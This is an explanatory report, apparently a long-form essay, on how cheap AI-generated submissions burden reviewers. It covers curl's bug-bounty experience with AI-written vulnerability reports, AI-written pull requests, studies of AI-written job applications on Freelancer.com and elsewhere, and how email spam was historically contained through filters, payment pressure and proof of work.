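Avasthi, a scientist who writes about open publishing, objects that the amount of sound work entering the record through arXiv is now limited by how many hours its volunteer moderators have. A researcher with AI agents and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days instead of months, so it is fair to object to treating a long list of papers as a sign of poor quality. But sound papers also need moderators' time, and if arXiv accepted every submission for moderation without having enough moderators, those papers would wait in the same queue as the weak ones.

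Sound papers vary greatly in how long they take to review. Reviewers can check some counterexamples by direct calculation, and authors can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Wang warned the panel that an AI-written proof can be confidently worded yet contain a mistake that both authors and reviewers miss, and Albert asked whether an AI checker might repeat the error of the AI that wrote the proof. Lean avoids that problem when checking the steps because it applies fixed logical rules. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper and judge whether the theorem matters.

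Most empirical research has nothing comparable. Software can rerun an economist's code and confirm that it produces the reported numbers, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the sample was suitable and whether something else could explain the result.

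## What happens to software projects when code and bug reports are cheap?

Volunteer software projects were among the first to complain about AI-written submissions, and some now refuse submissions from strangers. This happened even though software should be easier to check than most research, because a computer can run it.

Most of these projects are open source, which means they publish their code for anyone to use and change. Outsiders send them patches, which are proposed code changes, and vulnerability reports, which describe flaws an attacker could exploit. Maintainers have to assess both, often in their spare time. The developer Daniel Stenberg told a conference in early 2026 that the median project has just one maintainer (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

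Stenberg founded curl, a data transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. A patch to such a program creates work long after its author has stopped working on it, because maintainers have to keep the new code working as everything around it changes. By Stenberg's count, developers have written and rewritten the average line of curl's code 4.14 times.

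### Why a false report takes so long to check

In July 2025, curl's security team had seven members, and each vulnerability report occupied three or four of them for 30 minutes to three hours each (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). A report that a chatbot can write in minutes therefore took the team 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

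One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. It included steps to reproduce the attack and output from a debugger, a program that shows what software is doing as it runs. But the function said to contain the flaw did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told the conference that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

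A good bug report includes a short program that triggers the flaw, so curl's team can run it and see the problem. If nothing happens, the report may still be correct, because the flaw may appear only in another version or with different settings. Someone then has to read the code. Asking the reporter often doesn't help, since many pass the question to a chatbot and send back its reply. The team also can't safely ignore a report that looks weak, because so many devices run curl.

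### The curl bounty

In 2019, curl began offering a bug bounty, a payment to anyone who reported a real vulnerability. The awards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Reporters claimed them from the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded programme run by HackerOne, through whose website curl received reports. The programme gave 80 percent of each award to the finder and 20 percent to the project (HackerOne, 2026), but nobody paid the project for checking false reports.

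A 1 percent chance of a $500 award might be worth a few minutes with a chatbot to someone reporting a bug, but not an evening's work.

Most reports had been wrong even before AI made them easy to write. Stenberg posted that the programme had received 520 reports in its first six years. The team had confirmed 78 (15 percent) as vulnerabilities, and another 104 described ordinary bugs. It had marked only 11 as "AI slop", a common term for careless AI output.

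By early July 2025, only about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, and about 20 percent were AI slop. Excluding the slop would raise the confirmed share only to about 6 percent, so the reports that the team recognised as AI-written explain little of the fall in that share. Stenberg thought that bad reports that seemed to be written by people had also increased, but he suspected that AI had written some of these.

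Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the payments. A form asking reporters to declare any use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Publishing bad reports to shame their senders helped somewhat, but too many kept coming. In one week in December 2025, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne, and he confirmed none of them.

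The bounty ended in January 2026. Over its lifetime it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments.

### Did removing the reward work?

The number of reports fell in February, but curl had moved from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow had "dried out substantially" and wondered whether the move was partly responsible. GitHub's system proved awkward, so the project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

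Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports then rose to about twice the 2025 rate, but slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, and most were very good.

| Period | Reward | Reports per week | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | Yes | 1.7 on average | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About 2 | 5% |
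| Spring 2026 | No | 7 or 8 | 15–16% |

The slop didn't come back after the return to HackerOne in March, which suggests that the move to GitHub wasn't what had kept it away. Better AI tools can't fully explain the improvement either, since people reporting to paid programmes had the same tools and still sent many poor reports. Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In April, the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty because of a "massive increase" in poor reports.

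However, people send slop reports even when they aren't paid, and rewards don't always lower the quality of reports. A member of Stenberg's conference audience said that their project had never offered a bounty but had still seen a 600 percent increase in such reports. HackerOne, where many programmes pay, said that its submissions rose 76 percent in the year to March while the share describing real vulnerabilities held steady at about 25 percent.

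Removing the reward probably kept out people who were guessing for money. Improved AI tools are the obvious reason the remaining reporters got better at finding flaws, since removing the reward can't have had that effect. The tools added far more reports than ending the bounty prevented, so ending it didn't reduce the team's total workload.

Stenberg had worried that ending payments would also drive away skilled researchers. Some may have left, but in late May he expected curl to publish its thirtieth vulnerability of 2026 before the end of June (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). The bounty had produced about a dozen a year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2026 count includes flaws from every source, including companies testing their own AI tools.

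Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, received more than 30 invalid reports between mid-December and mid-January, according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project. Node.js first tried a different remedy, requiring reporters to have a minimum HackerOne score based on their earlier reports. From February, newcomers without a score had to contact the team through a chat service instead (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026).

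Node.js later lost its rewards too, but only because the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions in March. The score requirement was already in force by then, so it would be hard to attribute any later change in Node.js's reports to losing the rewards.

### When the reports are correct

HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty because AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Correct reports can take more work than false ones, which maintainers can close once they have disproved them. According to Stenberg, a real vulnerability also requires maintainers to judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, and write a public advisory while keeping in touch with the reporter and the rest of the team.

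If a project receives twice as many reports and the share it confirms triples from 5 to 15 percent, it has six times as many vulnerabilities to fix, even if it filters out every false report.

By late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team had earlier estimated that each report takes 1.5 to 12 hours to assess, so seven a week would take about 10 to 84 hours, not including time to write patches. Stenberg said that 18 reports arrived within 24 hours on one Thursday that month, as many as curl used to get in two months. He was spending nearly all his working days on reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

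When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend as curl. He called the poll unscientific, and overloaded maintainers were probably the most likely to answer.

Some correct reports also bring little benefit. AI models can try an enormous number of combinations of curl's settings, and Stenberg complains that many of the flaws they find involve combinations nobody is likely to use. The project can't simply dismiss these, because confirmed vulnerabilities normally get an entry in CVE, an international catalogue, and the reporter can appeal if curl refuses one. Every new entry also makes work for security teams elsewhere, who have to decide whether to update their own systems.

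In one such appeal, the disputed flaw affected only web addresses that began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The team fixed it in December 2025 but considered it too unlikely to matter. MITRE, which handled the appeal, asked the project three times between February and June 2026 for its reasons, then agreed with the team six months after the fix.

Submissions can also arrive in bulk. In early June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week-long review of curl's code, presumably using OpenAI's models, and gave the team a list of 22 issues. According to Stenberg, a week later the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The team already had 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with the next release.

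### Closing for a month

In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports, except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers used the time to rest and review patches that had been waiting. Stenberg said the decision was possibly the project's best in a long while.

Stenberg had feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive as soon as curl reopened. He said only seven came in the first week, and the team confirmed one. The rate was still low a week later. Evidently, some people who would have reported in July did not wait until August to do so. They may have reported bugs to other projects instead, since Stenberg also belongs to security teams that stayed open and saw no real slowdown.

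The relief didn't last. curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities after a cycle of only six weeks. From October 26, the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Over 90 percent of recent reports had fallen below high severity. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take any less work, but hopes that more people will share it. That depends on outsiders volunteering to assess reports, which most volunteers so far have not done.

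### Will projects run out of flaws?

The surge could be temporary if AI is mostly uncovering old mistakes. A developer of HAProxy, which distributes web traffic between servers, commented on Stenberg's April post that some newly reported bugs were more than ten years old. The developer expected fewer bug reports and fewer urgent releases once the project had worked through them.

Curl's own use of AI gives this some support. In October 2025, the team finished reviewing 809 possible problems found by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 120 of them (15 percent) led to fixes, and Stenberg already saw diminishing returns from further scans. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan the code for the team. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of checking, the team agreed that one was real.

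But when a tool stops finding flaws, ones it can't recognise may remain. Curl's developers fixed dozens more vulnerabilities after the Mythos scan, and they merge about ten changes a day, any of which may contain a new mistake. Projects may eventually reach a steady rate, as Stenberg has heard suggested, but curl's figures up to October don't show that it has.

Scans that a project runs itself are easier to manage than reports from outside. The team can work through the findings at its own pace, and it doesn't have to negotiate with 120 reporters about credit and severity. Fixing a flaw found by a scan also prevents several people from reporting it later.

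### AI-written pull requests

Patches usually arrive as pull requests, which maintainers can discuss and test before merging. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,000 pull requests made by five AI coding agents on GitHub. Projects accepted these less often than those written by people. One developer using an agent submitted as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years.

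*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests written with Anthropic's Claude Code. Maintainers merged 84 percent of them, compared with 91 percent of similar pull requests written by people. Rejections were therefore nearly twice as common, but that difference is small compared with how much the number of pull requests could grow. Just over half of the merged Claude Code pull requests needed no further changes.

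These merge rates probably overstate how often projects accept agent-written patches from strangers, because many people who use agents are regular contributors who know what the project wants. The rates are also from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since.

Several projects restricted pull requests in early 2026. In January, the drawing-software project tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Ghostty, a terminal program, limited AI-assisted pull requests to problems its maintainers had already agreed to address. In February, GitHub added settings that let any project turn off pull requests or restrict them to approved collaborators.

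Ghostty's rule seems the better targeted of these because it lets maintainers decide whether they want a change before anyone writes it. It also lets newcomers contribute, and projects need them. According to Stenberg, 29 of the 43 people who wrote code for curl's September 2026 release had never written code for curl before. A project that accepts code only from existing collaborators saves reviewing time but may later struggle to replace its maintainers.

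Maintainers disagree about whether an outsider's code is still worth having. Steve Ruiz, who founded tldraw, argued that once AI makes code easy to write, a maintainer who understands the project may as well generate it themselves. Stenberg told his conference audience that AI-written fixes were never good, yet in his later guide he asks reporters to include a patch, because even an imperfect one helps the team understand the flaw. Which view applies depends on the patch. One that shows exactly where a hidden flaw lies saves the maintainer from searching for it, but one that adds an unrequested feature mostly gives the maintainer more code to read.

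### Review inside companies

Companies face the same imbalance between writing and checking, but they pay for both and can decide how employees divide their time. *The AI Productivity Paradox*, by the software analytics company Faros AI (2025), used records from more than 10,000 developers to compare teams with different levels of AI use. Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, but review took 91 percent longer.

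A standard result about queues, known as Little's law, shows how these changes combine:

average number in review = number arriving per day × average days in review.

If arrivals grew as much as merges, about 3.8 times as many pull requests (1.98 × 1.91) would be in review at once. This suggests the bottleneck had moved towards review, which fits the account of the American technology company where engineers spent more time correcting colleagues' AI-written code.

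The Faros figures are correlations, and the company sells tools for measuring such problems. Teams that adopted AI early may also have differed in other ways. Review time includes waiting, so the 91 percent increase doesn't mean reviewers put 91 percent more effort into each change. The number of tasks grew far less than the number of pull requests, perhaps because developers split their work into more pieces or had to make more corrections.

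AI can also do some of the reviewing. Curl uses two AI tools to check pull requests, and they regularly catch mistakes before the code is merged. Stenberg uses them in addition to human reviewers, so a person still has to read the code.

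## What do AI-written job applications do to hiring?

Employers usually have to choose whom to interview from what candidates have written, whereas a software maintainer can run a patch to see whether it works. Employers now have far more applications to read. Those using the recruiting software Ashby received 291 per hire in early 2026, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026). Their average recruiter makes about seven hires a quarter, which means about 2,100 applications, or more than 30 every working day.

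The average job on Greenhouse, another recruiting platform, attracts about 254 applicants, and applications per recruiter have risen 412 percent, according to Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*. Royle doesn't say when the rise began. Both companies sell software for handling applications, and their customers aren't a representative sample of employers.

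### How much of the increase comes from AI?

Applications per hire can rise without anyone sending more applications, because the ratio also rises when employers hire fewer people and falls when they hire more. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) shows that applications to the company's American customers stayed flat from January to August 2026 while hires rose 27.7 percent, so applications per hire fell from 249 to 199.

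Figures from a third vendor can roughly separate the effect of more applications from that of less hiring. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* (2026) puts hiring 30 percent below its 2021 level, with recruiting teams 14 percent smaller and each recruiter handling 93 percent more applications. Total applications have therefore grown by about 66 percent (0.86 × 1.93), and applications per hire by a factor of 2.4. The fall in hiring alone would have raised applications per hire by 43 percent.

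AI is only one possible cause of the 66 percent. The recruitment firm Appcast describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market (HRTechEdge, 2026), and people who can't find work keep applying for longer. Job sites also let people send a stored CV with one click before ChatGPT existed. AI lets people tailor each application as well, and some tools submit applications automatically. Royle reports that, for about $20, a job-seeker can buy software advertised as applying automatically to every job on Greenhouse.

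The timing doesn't show that AI in particular caused the increase either. Ashby's figure peaked at 319 applications per hire at the end of 2024 and has since fallen slightly, even though AI tools have improved greatly.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. Applications per job rose from 28.9 before ChatGPT's release to 62.7 afterwards. The number of jobs fell 17 percent, while the number of applicants rose 46 percent. The average applicant sent 12.8 applications, up from 10.4, although the later period was three months shorter. People who had never won a job on the site sent 21 percent of the applications, up from 13 percent. AI probably helped some of them apply, but the researchers could observe only the site's own AI tool, which applicants used for 14 percent of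 the later applications.

### What a tailored application used to tell employers

Galdin and Silbert also examined whether employers had lost useful information. They had a language model score each application 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the goal. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, but an application that nearly duplicated another by the same person got no credit for tailoring.

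Applicants on the site also name a price, so the researchers could express the value of a better application in dollars. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting their price by $25.67. By mid-2024, this helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. The average asking price was about $150 before ChatGPT and slightly lower afterwards.

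Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value tailored applications. Tailoring took time, if only a minute or two, and workers who spent longer on an application were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024, an application's tailoring score no longer predicted ratings. Applications written with the site's AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for applications before ChatGPT, and the AI-written applications that took longer tended to score lower.

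Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a similar decline when they studied 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site. They measured tailoring more simply, by how closely the words in a letter matched those in the job description. In April 2023, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a tailored letter at one click. After that, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 51 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers fell by 79 percent.

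Applicants used the tool for only about 17 percent of letters after its launch. But employers couldn't tell which ones, so they had reason to discount every well-tailored letter, including those that applicants had written themselves. Some of the decline may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month before the tool's launch. Both studies used the same website, so employers elsewhere may not have reacted as strongly.

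### Does a better letter still win interviews?

Cui and colleagues compared members who had access to the tool with those who didn't. Using it raised the callback rate by about 3.6 percentage points from a baseline of 7 percent, though the estimate is imprecise. The gain faded after two months, perhaps because employers learned to recognise the letters. Most people sent the AI draft with little or no editing. The same worker won more offers when they edited for longer, but this may be because people edit more carefully when a job suits them.

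A randomised experiment in the Netherlands found no clear gain in interviews from using ChatGPT to write application letters. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students write letters to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC, and let a random group use ChatGPT 3.5. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing who had used AI. ChatGPT raised the overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, mainly by improving the openings and closings, and weaker writers gained most.

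The recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter, and ChatGPT didn't measurably improve either. Students with ChatGPT made over a third fewer language errors, but they also used longer words, which made their letters harder to read. The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a modest gain. It also measured how likely recruiters said they were to invite each student, not how many interviews followed.

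The letters may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, an application before ChatGPT was about 90 words long, so showing that you had read the job description was a large part of the task. The students' letters averaged about 430 words and had to explain why the student wanted the job, which is information a chatbot doesn't have unless the student provides it.

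In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters judge some of the same letters. The recruiters couldn't identify AI-assisted letters better than chance. When told which letters involved AI, they rated the best letters written without it more highly. A strong letter written without AI can therefore still benefit an applicant, but only if the employer can find out that AI wasn't used.

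### Can employers still pick the right people?

AI can make candidates harder or easier to tell apart, depending on whose letters it improves more. Suppose an expert's letter would score 8 points without AI and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 4 to the novice's, the scores become 9 and 8, and the employer can barely distinguish them. If AI adds 4 points to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the scores become 12 and 5, and the employer can distinguish them more easily.

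In 2023, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright tested this for *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* with 343 people who wrote pitches for a job or a start-up. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in the field.

Access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4 to 9 percent, and evaluators were willing to pay 6 to 9 percent more for further evidence, such as a background check. ChatGPT generally helped novices slightly more than experts, but among writers from non-English-speaking countries it helped experts more, and there was some evidence that screening accuracy improved.

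The overall loss of accuracy was small, and the simplest measure of error showed no clear change. Writers always produced the ChatGPT version by revising an earlier draft, so part of the difference may come from writing a second draft. However, the evaluators knew which writers could use ChatGPT, while most employers don't know this about applicants and so may make more mistakes.

Pitches became more alike in this experiment, while applications on Freelancer.com became more varied. The two results are consistent because everyone in the experiment could use ChatGPT for the second version, whereas only some applicants on the website used AI.

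Galdin and Silbert's simulation showed larger effects. They estimated how the market worked before ChatGPT, then removed written applications, so that employers could judge workers only by price, reputation and a few other details. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tended to require higher pay, so they couldn't easily compete on price.

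The simulation is closer to a worst case than to the 2024 market, in which employers still placed some value on tailoring. Employers can also ask for other evidence. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10 percent of a job before offering the rest. The model also estimates ability from the time workers spent on applications and the prices they asked, so it may underrate a good programmer who applies in a hurry.

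Hiring and completion rates on the site changed little. After ChatGPT's release, the share of jobs that employers filled fell by 3 percent and the completion rate fell by 1 percent. Cui and colleagues found no evidence that the AI tool had changed overall hiring or completion. But completion is a crude measure of match quality, since a job to build a website counts as complete even if the website is mediocre.

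The economic models also suggest a modest total loss. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1 percent, and Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate an efficiency loss of up to 0.8 percent. Employers in the simulation gained by less than 1 percent, because paying lower wages roughly made up for hiring less able people. The loss fell on workers as a group, especially the strong candidates who lost jobs.

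### More applications, lower odds

Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Royle that hiring has entered an "AI doom loop". Candidates who hear nothing send more applications, employers use AI to filter them, and candidates respond by applying to even more jobs.

Suppose a job-seeker wants a 90 percent chance of getting at least one interview. If 8 percent of applications lead to an interview, they need to send 28, and if only 4 percent do, they need to send 57. When everyone sends twice as many applications and employers hold the same number of interviews, the chance per application halves again. Lower odds may discourage some people, but someone out of work may have to keep applying.

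So far, the loop seems weaker than Chait's name for it suggests. On Freelancer.com, the chance that an application would win the job fell to 45 percent of its earlier level. The average worker would have had to send 2.2 times as many applications to win as many jobs as before, but sent only about a quarter more than before. Applications per hire at Ashby's customers have fallen slightly since 2024, which wouldn't happen if each round of the loop kept adding more applications.

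Employers who screen applications with a system like ChatGPT may give candidates another reason to use AI. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it consistently gave higher scores to those it had helped write. In a survey reported in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026), only 21 percent of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

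Perry's figures show how hiring at Ashby's customers has changed:

| | 2021 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that led to an interview | 7–8% | 3.6% (technical jobs), 4.7% (business jobs) |
| People interviewed per technical hire | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Interview hours per technical hire | 18.0 | 23.3 |
| Share of hires who applied directly | 38% | 52% |

Employers now reject a larger share of applicants before the interview, but they still interview more people for each hire. AI probably didn't start the increase in interviewing, because interview hours rose sharply in 2022 and have been stable since mid-2023.

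### Are employers turning to people they know?

If written applications reveal less, employers might rely more on reputations and personal contacts. This seems to have happened on Freelancer.com. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth $28 to a worker before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024. Cui and colleagues found that the link between past reviews and callbacks grew by about 5 percent, but the link between past reviews and job offers didn't change.

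Ashby's customers moved in the opposite direction, with direct applicants rising to 52 percent of hires while referrals and candidates recruiters had approached each fell to about 17 percent. Direct applicants have made up more than half of hires since early 2023, so most of this shift happened too early for AI to be a likely cause. Employers may be finding enough suitable people among the larger number who apply.

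A referral may still help an individual more than it used to, since the odds for other applicants have fallen. To find out, researchers would need to know how many referred candidates were not hired. Some evidence suggests that recruiters return to people they already know about. In Gem's *Benchmarks Report 2026*, 46 percent of the hires that recruiters had sought out were already in the employer's database, up from 26 percent in 2021.

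### Has hiring become slower?

The extra applications have not clearly slowed hiring. Since 2021, the average time from application to accepted offer at Ashby's customers has stayed between 45 and 51 days for technical jobs and between 36 and 41 days for business jobs. Ashby (2026) also found that applications per hire had doubled in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, while hiring outcomes stayed largely the same.

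Other evidence is mixed. The job site Indeed told Axios that filling a job takes almost 25 percent longer than before the pandemic, but that period includes several years before ChatGPT was released. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports that the median time to fill non-executive jobs fell over the past year (SHRM, 2026). Greenhouse found that a third of openings close without a hire, but employers also advertise jobs they aren't actively trying to fill, so this doesn't show that they couldn't find anyone suitable.

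### Was a polished letter ever a fair test?

Some people would welcome the decline of the application letter. An employer hiring a programmer has little reason to prefer the one who writes the most elegant letter. AI could help strong candidates who write poorly or are applying in a second language compete on equal terms. LeadDev acknowledges this argument but warns that good candidates may go unnoticed.

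The studies partly support the claim that letters were a poor guide. Before ChatGPT, workers whose applications scored one standard deviation higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. But among hired workers, the score alone explained only about 1 percent of the variation in this outcome. It might have explained more among all applicants, since employers had already turned down most of them.

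In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, evaluators struggled to tell which pitches came from people with real experience, even without ChatGPT. Half of the pitches did, and answering "50 percent" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25. The evaluators averaged 0.30 because they were often confidently wrong.

The evidence that employers unfairly rewarded polish is weaker. Galdin and Silbert separated the two parts of their score and found that, before ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring highly but placed no measurable value on general quality, which included good English. Employers seem to have wanted people who had understood the job. Tailoring may still have been harder for people working in a second language, but on this site AI mostly weakened a signal that applicants had paid attention to the job.

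Help with language alone may avoid this problem. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wiles and colleagues on a similar platform, where software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar made applicants more likely to find work without making employers less satisfied. The applicants still had to write the text themselves, so employers could learn something from what they chose to say.

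None of these studies shows whether AI has helped people from poorer or less connected families get better jobs. The answer will depend partly on what employers use in place of letters. Reviews and work history are harder to fake, but capable newcomers don't have them yet.

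## How was email spam contained, and does that work for AI-made content?

Email providers had to decide how to handle messages from strangers long before employers received AI-written letters. Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, is the longest-running case of submissions that cost almost nothing to send. Nobody managed to stop people from sending it, but providers kept most of it away from readers. They could do this partly because they have no obligation to senders.

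### How one sale in 12 million emails could pay

Spammers rarely publish their financial accounts, so Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured spammers' sales by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely). The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed orders from Storm's controllers to the computers sending the spam. They changed the orders in transit so that the emails linked to the researchers' own harmless copies of the advertised websites. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, so nobody received extra spam.

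One of the copies was an online pharmacy. When a visitor pressed the checkout button, the site recorded an attempted purchase and showed an error message without asking for payment details. The campaign ran for 26 days in spring 2008.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347.6 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

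The 28 orders, one for every 12 million emails, would have brought in $2,732. The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5 percent of the botnet, so they estimated that the whole campaign took in around $9,500 on each day it was active, or $3.5 million a year if it ran every day.

Spammers usually worked on commission and kept up to half of each sale, so a million emails earned the sender about $4. Commercial spam services charged almost $80 per million, about 20 times as much. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves, with few costs beyond the wages of two or three good programmers. By contrast, a company that advertises by post pays at least $250 per thousand letters, so it has to choose recipients who might buy.

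The estimates are rough because they are based on only 28 orders, and the researchers warned against applying their response rate to other campaigns. Still, the profit margin seems to have been thin, which suggests that even modest obstacles could make some spam unprofitable.

### Filters and block lists

Statistical filters compare the words in a new message with those in earlier spam and legitimate mail. Spammers responded by varying their text. The Storm botnet assembled each email from templates and word lists, so no two were identical. Filters also gave spammers a reason to send more, since fewer of their messages got through.

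Block lists identify computers that have recently sent spam, whatever their messages contain. The list that Kanich and colleagues followed held 4 to 6 million internet addresses at a time. After one of Storm's computers appeared on the list, most mail providers accepted less of that computer's email, although other filters may have caused some of the drop. Spammers got around block lists by sending from hijacked computers that had no history of spam.

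Sender authentication lets a mail server check that a message comes from the domain it names, such as a bank's. It doesn't show that the sender is honest, because a spammer can authenticate a newly bought domain. But it makes a domain with a good reputation harder to impersonate, so providers can rely more on a domain's past behaviour.

These defences worked well together. The researchers also had Storm send its pharmacy spam to test accounts. Of every 100,000 messages, about 7 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through 131. These figures cover a single campaign, but most users would have seen little of it.

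Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, cite an estimate that 56 percent of email was spam in November 2003, or about 127 spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones. In a test that September, the best commercial filters let through only 6 for every 100. Filters therefore reduced spam to a small share of the mail people read, even though it remained a large share of the mail sent.

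### Laws and botnet shutdowns

Anti-spam law did little to reduce the volume of spam. A US law that took effect in January 2004 banned false sender details and required marketers to let people unsubscribe. By June, spam had risen to 65 percent of all email, according to the same company's estimates. A ban works on businesses that authorities can identify and fine, but much of the spam came from hijacked computers controlled by people who might live in another country. The law may still have improved the behaviour of ordinary marketers, which the overall figure wouldn't show.

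Shutting down botnets reduced spam quickly but temporarily. In November 2008, network providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company that several botnets depended on. Spam fell sharply at once, then recovered over the following months as the botnets moved elsewhere. Hijacked computers were also easy to replace. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the Storm botnet could infect 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day through its own spam, and by 2011 criminals could buy access to a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10.

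### Cutting off the money

Spammers could easily replace computers and domain names, but not bank accounts. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed nearly a billion links from spam to identify the businesses each sale depended on. They also placed more than 100 orders for the advertised medicines, replica luxury goods and software, and noted which bank took each payment. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

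A spammer could replace a domain name within minutes for about a dollar, but finding a new bank took days or weeks because few banks would accept such risky customers. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks involved. They expected issuers could update a list of these banks faster than sellers could open new accounts.

In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods. Brand owners made test purchases and reported the sellers' accounts to the card networks, which could fine the sellers' banks. Krebs on Security (2012) quoted a manager of one sales network who described fines of $25,000 for each domain name that included a drug brand such as Viagra.

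In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tested the effect by placing orders with 40 sales networks over two years. After a complaint, the seller's account usually disappeared within 30 days. The seller moved to another bank in 69 percent of these cases, compared with 45 percent when an account closed without a complaint. A forced move could cost a seller more than $1 million, because banks hold back part of the revenue from risky customers and may keep it.

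Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most, because the brand owner pursued every seller and every new account. Six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints had no working replacement, compared with 8 of the 44 that closed without a complaint. These numbers are too small to prove much on their own, but the sellers' announcements support them. One network told its partners in November 2011 that it was closing until it could find a new way to take payments, and a participant in a Russian forum wrote that all such software programmes had closed.

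Pharmacies had more money and more banks, and most survived. To catch test purchasers, some began asking customers for a phone call, a copy of their driving licence or a prescription. This also put off real customers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of orders still went through.

Pressure on payments worked because many spammers depended on a few banks. It does nothing about spam that spreads viruses or steals passwords, since those senders don't need the victim to pay by card.

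### Why postage paid in computing time failed

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed another approach, known as proof of work, in which the sender's computer solves a puzzle for each email. A few seconds of computing per email would hardly bother someone writing to a friend, but would slow down anyone writing to millions.

Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently, is the best-known version. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary value, then keeps changing that value until the hash begins with a required number of zeros. This can take many attempts, but the recipient's computer needs only one calculation to check the answer. The address and time prevent a spammer from using one solution for many emails.

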